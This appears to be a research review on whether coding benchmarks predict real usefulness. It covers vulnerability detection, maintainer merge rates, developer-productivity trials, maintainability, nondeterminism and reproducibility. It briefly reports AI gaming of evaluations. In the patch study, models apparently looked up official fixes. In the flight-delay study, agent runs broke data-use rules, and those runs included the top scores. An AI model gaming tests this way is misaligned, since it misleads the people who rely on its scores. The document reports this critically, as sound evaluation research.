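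### Can anyone judge a function on its own?

One vulnerable function in DiverseVul comes from TensorFlow, a machine learning library. It divides a number by `num_splits`, and the program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. If all the code that calls the function rules out zero first, there is no vulnerability. A developer would check that code, but a model in this kind of test isn't given it.

Risse and colleagues had two security researchers examine the 151 functions in their samples that really were vulnerable. In every case, the researchers judged that the function's code alone was not enough to establish the flaw. They also tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each of 90 functions labelled safe vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

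This standard is demanding, because almost any C function that receives a pointer is safe if its callers are careful and unsafe if they aren't. The result shows that nobody can be certain from the function alone. But an experienced reviewer could still say which functions look risky, so the result doesn't rule out doing better than chance.

A vulnerability detector can score well on BigVul and Devign, the two most popular datasets, without following what the code does. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function, not on word order. Its F1 was 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector scored 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best scored 68%. On DiverseVul it scored only 11%, against 48% for the best detector. It is less certain whether the published detectors relied on such shortcuts, but their scores on BigVul and Devign can't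 rule it out.

### Current models on isolated functions

A paired test makes such shortcuts harder to use. The model is given a vulnerable function and, separately, its repaired version, and gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran this test on six sets of C and C++ pairs with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. With the function's text and no tools, the models got between 6% and 25% of pairs right.

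These scores are below the 25% of pairs that flipping a coin for each function would get right, because the models usually gave the same answer for both versions. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and got 11% right. Its F1 of 0.67 was the highest of the seven models, but a program that flagged every function would get the same score. Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7% of the pairs right and only 1.9% the wrong way round, so it could sometimes detect what the repair had changed, but a ranking by F1 would have put it below GPT-5.2.

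Scores on this test have barely improved in two years. GPT-4 got 13% of PrimeVul's pairs right in 2024, and the seven newer models got 7% to 18% of a sample of them right. Models have improved so much at other programming tasks that the test itself may well be at fault. One possible reason is missing context, and another is the wrong labels that remain, especially in the older datasets.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of 67 open models. Among pairs of nearly equal length, it typically scored the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used word frequencies. So the text contains some clue to the label. But the classifier did little better than chance on pairs where the repair had removed code, which suggests that it had mostly learned to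 detect the checks that repairs tend to add.

### What changes when models get the context

Li (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, attributes earlier low scores to missing context. Li tested 13 models on 2,000 vulnerable programs and their repaired versions, with the relevant surrounding code included. The best models reached 67% accuracy, which is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing but still far from dependable.

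*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found the opposite. Every model it tested, including GPT-5 Mini, did best overall with no added context. The two results are compatible if the choice of context matters more than the amount. When *SecVulEval* (2025) asked models to identify the context needed to judge a function, they often missed important parts, such as the function's arguments.

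More recent work has a program select the context. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that does this for whole repositories, and reports that Claude and GPT models found considerably more flaws with it than when they judged functions one by one. The system also did better than agents that were free to explore the repository, because the agents stopped before they had looked at many of the functions. The developers tested their own system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. *VulnGym* (2026) provides a benchmark that could support one. It marks the flaws in real repositories and the code leading to them, so researchers can see where an agent's search went wrong.

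Running the code may help even more than reading it. Zhang and Chen note that in a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, autonomous AI systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities in projects totalling 54 million lines, and patched 43 of them. Their own agent ran code to produce evidence of a defect for more than 20,000 functions, at a cost of about $60,000. The agent was given the function to examine and the developers' fix, so its task was much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still, a low score on isolated functions is poor evidence that a model can't find vulnerabilities when it can search the repository and run code to check for them.

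## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness and maintainability in real projects?

Even a benchmark with realistic tasks and careful grading measures only whether a model's code passes tests. Developers who use a coding assistant also need the project's maintainers to accept the code, hope to finish sooner than they would without it, and want the code to stay easy to change.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. A patch may pass every test but duplicate a function the project already has, so the maintainer sends it back. A patch the maintainer accepts may have taken the developer longer to request, check and correct than it would have taken to write. And a feature built in half the usual time may have code so tangled that the next feature takes twice as long.

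### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by language models (METR, 2026). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would usually expect a contributor to supply.

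Reviewers differ about what is good enough. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. We calculate from the published counts that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21%, which the adjustment raises to 31%. So the maintainers accepted a little over a third of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with two thirds of the human ones.

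The standard error understates the uncertainty in the 24-point gap because it doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% rate for human patches. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would be about 18 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was strict.

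METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one. If over-strict tests are more common than that, as later audits of Verified suggest, the true gap is somewhat smaller, though it is unlikely to disappear.

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke code elsewhere, and others passed low-coverage tests without solving the reported problem. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of its additional passing patches had quality problems that kept them from being merged. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

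METR also converted the results into a "time horizon", the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
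| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are shaky, because the tasks in Verified don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. The large difference between the last two columns is more reliable than any single entry. Still, GPT-5 ranks slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when judged by tests but behind it when judged by maintainers, which fits its weaker code quality. A small lead on a benchmark may therefore not mean that maintainers would accept more of a model's code.

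It is unclear whether newer models are closing the gap between test scores and merge rates. METR estimates that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. But the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the estimate includes only models that led the field at their release.

### What a chance to revise would change

METR's study compared models' first attempts at patches with the final versions of human patches that the projects had merged. The models received no review comments and had no chance to revise, whereas a developer normally fixes and resubmits a patch that a maintainer sends back. The gap between the model and human patches would probably be smaller after a round or two of review.

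The Decoder reported that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged", which is more than the experiment can show. METR says it isn't claiming a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality.

But many of the patches needed more than minor cleanup. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. Even by that looser standard, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points below their test score before any adjustment. Someone would have to explain what was wrong with the patches that fell short and check the next version. A patch accepted on the third try may have taken more time than it saved, which a merge rate doesn't measure.

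### Do the tools save developers time?

In two early experiments, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task faster, by 56% in the first and by 21% in the second, which was at Google. But the task in the first experiment was to write a very basic web server and pass tests that the programmers could see. That task is unlike most software work and probably close to many examples in the model's training data.

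*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used real work. The 16 developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

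Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could be very small or large.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had finished in 80 minutes when it had taken about 119. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they misjudged what the AI contributed rather than being bad at judging time in general. This is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

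The developers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. But they believed it was making them faster, so any bias in their reports would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown. Someone new to a codebase, or starting a small project, could well be faster with the same tools.

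METR notes that the best models of early 2025 could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. A model can evidently solve around half of the benchmark and still slow down expert users.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

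| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now point to a speedup, but both new intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people choosier.

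All of this should make the measured speedup too small, because the people and tasks that would gain most from AI are missing. Tasks that developers submitted and then abandoned may have the same effect. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned, and if developers generally gave up on the longest of these, the rest would make working without AI look faster than it is. Times also became harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

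A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some support to this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the developers expected AI to shorten the missing tasks at least as much, including those tasks would raise the average speedup. The size of the increase is unknown because there are no data on tasks that weren't submitted.

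METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with them, and its first trial showed how unreliable such impressions are. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about expert developers using early-2025 tools, but poor evidence about later tools. The second trial is too compromised to give a new figure.

The trial's design also works less well as the tools improve, because people become less willing to work without them. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that would probably deter even more of the people who rely on AI.

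### Can someone else change the code later?

Developers who save time by using AI may lose more time later if the code is hard to work with. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without using AI.

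The new developers took about as long whether the code had been written with or without AI, and the quality of their results didn't differ significantly. A statistical model suggested that any benefit from the earlier use of AI was small at most and very uncertain. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, but that comparison was observational, so part of the difference may come from differences between the developers who used the assistant and those who didn't.

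This is the best direct evidence on human maintainers, and it is mildly reassuring. But the experiment ran in late 2024, when people typically guided the assistant closely, so it provides little evidence about code that an agent writes alone. Each new developer also made only one change. The quality scores come from CodeHealth, a measure that penalises known signs of confusing code. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the measure, though the completion times don't depend on it.

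In studies of newer agents, researchers have mostly replaced the second developer with another agent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task. An agent rewrote the missing functions, and its version had to pass the existing tests. Then an agent attempted the original task twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent's code.

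Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), by up to 13.1 points. The average change across all 16 was a drop of 3.8 points. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human-written code 64% of the time.

Common complexity measures generally didn't explain the failures. Differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted them better. For example, one version of a function might raise an error for an empty value while the other returns nothing. Existing tests may not cover the difference, but the next change can depend on it. A score based on the structure of the code could miss such problems, which is also a reason for caution about *Echoes of AI*.

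The study's design probably exaggerates the disadvantage of agent code in two ways. Patel and colleagues dropped cases in which the agent's rewrite had already fixed the problem in the second task, though in those cases the agent's code was arguably better than the original. The models may also have seen the human code and its fix in training, and a remembered fix is easier to apply to the code it was written for.

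### What happens over several changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents *SWE-Maintain*, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three successive changes, taken from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes starting from the code as the developers left it, and also from the code as the agent left it. The researchers ran five coding systems on two models, which gave 1,996 comparisons.

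Agents solved 5.6 points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. On the first change, where both runs start from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap was much larger under a stricter standard, which also requires the tests from all earlier changes to pass:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Comparisons | Success from developers' code | Success from own code |
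|---|---|---|---|
| Fails tests from earlier changes | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all of them | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Most of the failures came from mistakes in the agent's earlier work. The 1.9% is low partly because nobody asked the agent to repair those mistakes, and it couldn't see the tests that would have revealed them. The mistakes also hindered new work. Agents that started from the faulty code solved the new task, judged on its own, 7.6 points less often. In one case, an agent's first change handled text incorrectly, and its second change failed because it reused the same faulty logic.

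If the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the main problem agents leave behind is failures, rather than code that is hard to maintain. This seems to contradict Patel and colleagues, who found a disadvantage even though the agent code had passed its tests. But when we count only the new task, Pan and colleagues' interval for agent code that passed the earlier tests runs from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so it doesn't rule out an average drop of 3.8 points. The 647 cases were also easier than the rest, as the success rates from the developers' code show.

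In a real project, a reviewer would often have caught the failures before the next change began. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding step, and a team would hardly continue as if the feature existed. *SWE-Maintain* therefore better predicts how agents perform unsupervised than how they perform when somebody checks their work.

Other benchmarks have agents build on their own code for longer. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extend a program as its specification changes. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agents make their own design decisions and have to build on them later. *SWE-CI* (2026) derives each new requirement from the difference between the current code and a target version, so early mistakes affect later rounds. Patel and colleagues point out that *SlopCodeBench* doesn't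 compare agent code with human code. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether quality declines because of the agents or because the program is growing, which would cause problems for people too.

These observation periods are short. *Echoes of AI* has one follow-up change, Patel and colleagues have one, and *SWE-Maintain* has two, on projects with a median of 1,744 lines of code. By contrast, the projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average and had about 20,000 recorded changes. Problems that take years to build up, such as a codebase that none of its current developers understands, can't appear in experiments this short. In *SWE-Maintain*, the gap on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. This increase is a reason to run longer sequences, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

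### How to read a negative result: patches for six vulnerabilities

In August 2026, the security company 1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. According to 1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the patches were complete fixes with no unwanted side effects. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaved. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

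The paper and the blog post give different hypotheses for the study. In the paper, the researchers expected the models to leave a flaw open or create a new one more than 30% of the time. In the blog post, which 1Password revised after publication, they expected the models to succeed more than 67% of the time. These predictions are nearly opposite, and the same data confirm the first and refute the second. The measured percentages don't depend on either hypothesis, but a claim that the result "exceeded expectations" or fell short of them should carry little weight.

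The researchers generated 6,480 patches and excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. All the patches were for the same six flaws, and success varied considerably from one flaw to another. Thousands of attempts therefore give a precise estimate for those six but very little information about others. The 26% also doesn't represent vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers chose flaws whose official fixes were complex and touched several files, functions or code paths.

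Several settings made success less likely. Some prompts gave the model false information about the cause of the flaw or the right fix, to imitate a mistaken developer. The models produced clean fixes 15% of the time with wrong information and 31% of the time with carefully checked information. However, a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), cites a figure of 65.0% from the paper for correct guidance, so the size of this effect is unclear. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing. Both models also ran at their default effort settings, not the highest available.

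The Trail of Bits review found that 86% of the 3,067 patches it counted blocked the attack that came with the task. Blocking that attack is a much weaker standard than a complete fix. For Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often "escaped" certain characters in the user's input, marking them so that the program treats them as plain text and not as code. This can stop the known attack, but it leaves the unsafe component in place, and another input might reach it.

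Grading errors, by contrast, made the models look better on at least two of the flaws. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and flyingpenguin points out that the paper itself reports only 65.9% agreement between these grades and human review. For the Linux flaw, the official fix used as the answer key contained a bug, which the maintainers corrected in the next change. Of 783 patches, 248 contained the same bug, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. For the Chrome flaw, the graders accepted many patches that had only moved the problem elsewhere. These two cases are not enough to tell whether the grading errors outweigh the unfavourable settings.

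The study also has no human baseline. The Linux bug shows why that matters, since the kernel's own maintainers had made the same mistake in their first fix. A 54% failure rate would be far worse than that of experts if they failed 10% of the time under similar conditions, but about the same if they failed 50% of the time.

1Password stood to benefit from attention because this was its new research unit's first project. Its critics have interests too. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme to find and patch flaws in open-source software (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the 1Password paper uses two of that programme's patches as a case study of what goes wrong. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper's authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation, although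 its strongest evidence comes from problems that the researchers had reported themselves. The published patches are more useful than anyone's motives because other people can grade them again.

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that these two models often produced inadequate patches for complex flaws when run in an automated process with ordinary settings and sometimes faulty instructions. CyberScoop made the broader claim that generative AI is more likely to produce an exploitable patch or new bugs than to close a vulnerability. It also reported that 47% of fixes fully succeeded without new problems. That figure is close to the combined share of clean fixes and fixes that wrongly changed the program's behaviour, so it made the models look better than the study did.

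## Would the same study give the same result again?

Researchers usually report a coding agent's score from a single run. If they ran the test again the next day, they would probably get a slightly different score. Another team repeating the test two years later might get a very different score, or find that the model no longer exists.

There are three ways to check a result. Repeating a run means the same team runs the same set-up again. Reproducing a study means another team gets the same result from the original code and data. Replicating it means another team tests the claim with its own materials, such as a newer model or different tasks. The last two are harder to tell apart with commercial models, because a team that has all the original code may still have to use a newer version of the model.

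### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

Rounding can make a model's output differ between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's probabilities come from billions of additions, and a tiny difference can change which word it picks when two are close in probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing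 between "know" and "have". In one run "know" was more likely, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" was, by 46.65% to 46.64%.

The order of the additions depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs), and on how many requests the server handles together. A commercial service groups requests from many customers, so the group size changes with demand. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Willison (2025) quotes, gives this as the main reason nearly all such services return varying answers.

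Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation of a model's score across these combinations was between 0.8 and 2.3 points. With higher-precision arithmetic, it fell below 0.4 points.

People who run an open model themselves can remove more of the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for software that serves models. One test produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but only one in deterministic mode. Customers of a commercial model can't control how it is served.

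Variation that looks like hardware noise can come from a change in the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that Llama 3.2's standard template inserts the date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone made the outputs differ for up to 37.6% of prompts.

A model's code can vary between runs without changing the result. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct. They differed in things like variable names and comments.

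### How much do coding scores vary between runs?

Ouyang and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this in code generation, according to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026). They found that ChatGPT's answers to the same request varied considerably in correctness, style and complexity.

Small differences can grow more in a coding agent, because each action affects what the model sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. It ran each pairing ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

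Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. In one scaffold, it also lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that sets the temperature to zero for reproducibility may therefore get equally noisy scores and a weaker system.

In two runs of one Django task at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

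These were not frontier models, and the few results for stronger ones are mixed. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web development, repeated its full test three times for several commercial models. The standard deviation of the benchmark's grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The last two models' grades differed by only 0.001, so their order is not meaningful, but the gaps of 0.05 or more between groups of models are probably real. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 scored close to 96% in all three runs, though a score that high has little room to vary.

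Results on individual tasks are much less stable than the overall score. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two configurations that were identical until the end of the first attempt. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Most such changes cancel out. If each was equally likely to go either way, we would expect the overall scores to differ by only about one point. But on one small project, another model's score fell from 60% to 25% between identical runs.

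A company that tests agents on a single task of its own cannot average results across tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* studied this case by asking agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied slightly more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the six pairings' averages. When the researchers compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

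Publishing only the best run would have been even worse, because it broke the rules on using the data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, including the seven with the highest scores.

Variation also affects how far a user can rely on an agent. In its better scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests newer agents on other kinds of coding work, scores were two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one was enough.

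### How large does a difference have to be?

Even a model that gave identical answers every time would have an uncertain score, because a different set of tasks would have given a different one. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. This assumes that the tasks are a random, independent sample. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so the real margin for software issues in general is probably wider.

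Suppose that model A scores 80% and model B scores 78%. Their intervals overlap, but comparing the intervals wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks. The tasks that both solved or both failed can't show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the others:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 380 | 20 |
| A fails | 10 | 90 |

z = (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8

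The z value for the 2-point lead is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. If the models were equally good, each of the 30 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time by exact calculation (the z formula gives 7%). The data fit anything from a tie to a lead of about 4 points for A, so they don't show that the models are equal.

The same lead could be significant if the models disagreed on fewer tasks. If A alone solved 12 tasks and B alone solved 2, z would be 2.7. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each task, because the two totals aren't enough to run the test.

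*Coding Agents Have Converged* applied an exact version of the test to the SWE-bench leaderboards as they stood in July 2026. Among the top 30 entries on Verified, none of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries differed significantly. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 pairs did. The larger number of tasks made differences easier to detect, but neighbouring entries were also further apart, with a median gap of 42 tasks compared with one on Verified.

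The Verified leaderboard can still separate some entries that are further apart. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top 30, 194 differed significantly. About 22 would do so by chance even if all the systems were equally good. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 41 pairs remained significant.

Neighbouring systems on the leaderboard typically disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks, or 12%. In *WatchPoint*, two runs of the same model disagreed on about as many. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks are different, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between neighbours could be run-to-run variation.

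### More runs or more tasks?

If a model always solves the same 400 of 500 tasks and never solves the rest, every run gives 80%. Repeating the test then adds nothing, though other tasks might give a different score. If a model instead has an 80% chance of solving each task, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and averaging several runs reduces the error.

Real models are somewhere in between. In one scaffold, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. A single run estimates how it would do on similar issues with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. We calculate that even an unlimited number of runs would reduce this only to about 3.6, because the choice of tasks causes most of the error. The margin for estimating its performance on these 500 tasks alone is about 2.2 points with a single run, and more runs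 can bring that close to zero.

Repeated runs are therefore most useful for comparing two systems on a fixed benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, each system needs about

runs = 2 × (s / d)² × (1.96 + 0.84)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system and a 1-point difference takes 36. A 10-point difference may need only one. The calculation covers only these tasks, so a technique that wins after 36 runs on Verified could still lose on other software.

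Some newer benchmarks require repeats. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, and DeepSWE uses four. But repeats run on the same day can't reveal a problem that affects all of them, such as a change the provider made to the model the week before.

### Can other teams reproduce published studies?

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to reproduce studies that used OpenAI's models. They started with 78 papers from ICSE 2024 and added seven from another leading conference because those seven had badges, which conferences award to papers that share their artifacts (code, data and instructions).

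Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete artifacts. Only five of the 18 had artifacts that could run. The others had problems such as missing files, unspecified library versions and faulty code. At least four of the 18 relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, sometimes using only part of the original experiment. The team counted an original value as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. By this standard, two studies were partly reproduced and the other three were not reproduced. The table gives one result from each study.

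| Task and measure | Original value | 95% range of new results | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising PHP code, score | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-matching patterns, first attempt correct | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% | Not reproduced |
| Detecting vulnerabilities, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
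| Analysing Hadoop logs, score | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

Noisy results meet this standard more easily, because a wide range is more likely to contain the original value. The vulnerability study's original precision falls inside the new range partly because that range is 28 points wide, so the match is weak evidence that the result is reproducible. The log study was so stable that an original value could miss the range by a few thousandths and count as a failure. Five studies are also too few to give a reliable success rate for the field.

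Most of the obstacles to reproducing a study have nothing to do with language models. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tested a random sample of 100 artifacts from ICSE papers published between 2015 and 2024 on all kinds of topics. The work took about 650 hours. They got 40 artifacts to run completely and another 24 to run in part, and fully reproduced the original results for 14. Of the 40 that ran completely, 12 gave different results, and the output of another 12 could not be adequately compared with the paper.

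Angermeir and colleagues got 5 of 18 apparently complete artifacts (28%) to run, compared with 40% for Muttakin and colleagues. That difference could easily be due to chance, so these two studies don't show that research on language models is harder to rerun than other software engineering research.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, which carries the subtitle "A Reproducibility Crisis", covered far more papers but didn't rerun any. They inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and their artifacts for seven kinds of problem:

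| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 35.9% |
| Missing or incomplete code | 35.5% |
| Missing version information | 32.2% |
| Unclear software or hardware requirements | 21.1% |
| Missing models, prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Missing or poorly described data | 8.0% |
| Poor instructions | 3.6% |

Only 13.3% of the papers had none of these problems, but some of the others may still be reproducible. Using a proprietary model is enough to count as restricted access, for example, and a competent programmer can often work out a missing library version. A study with no visible problems could also fail when somebody reruns it.

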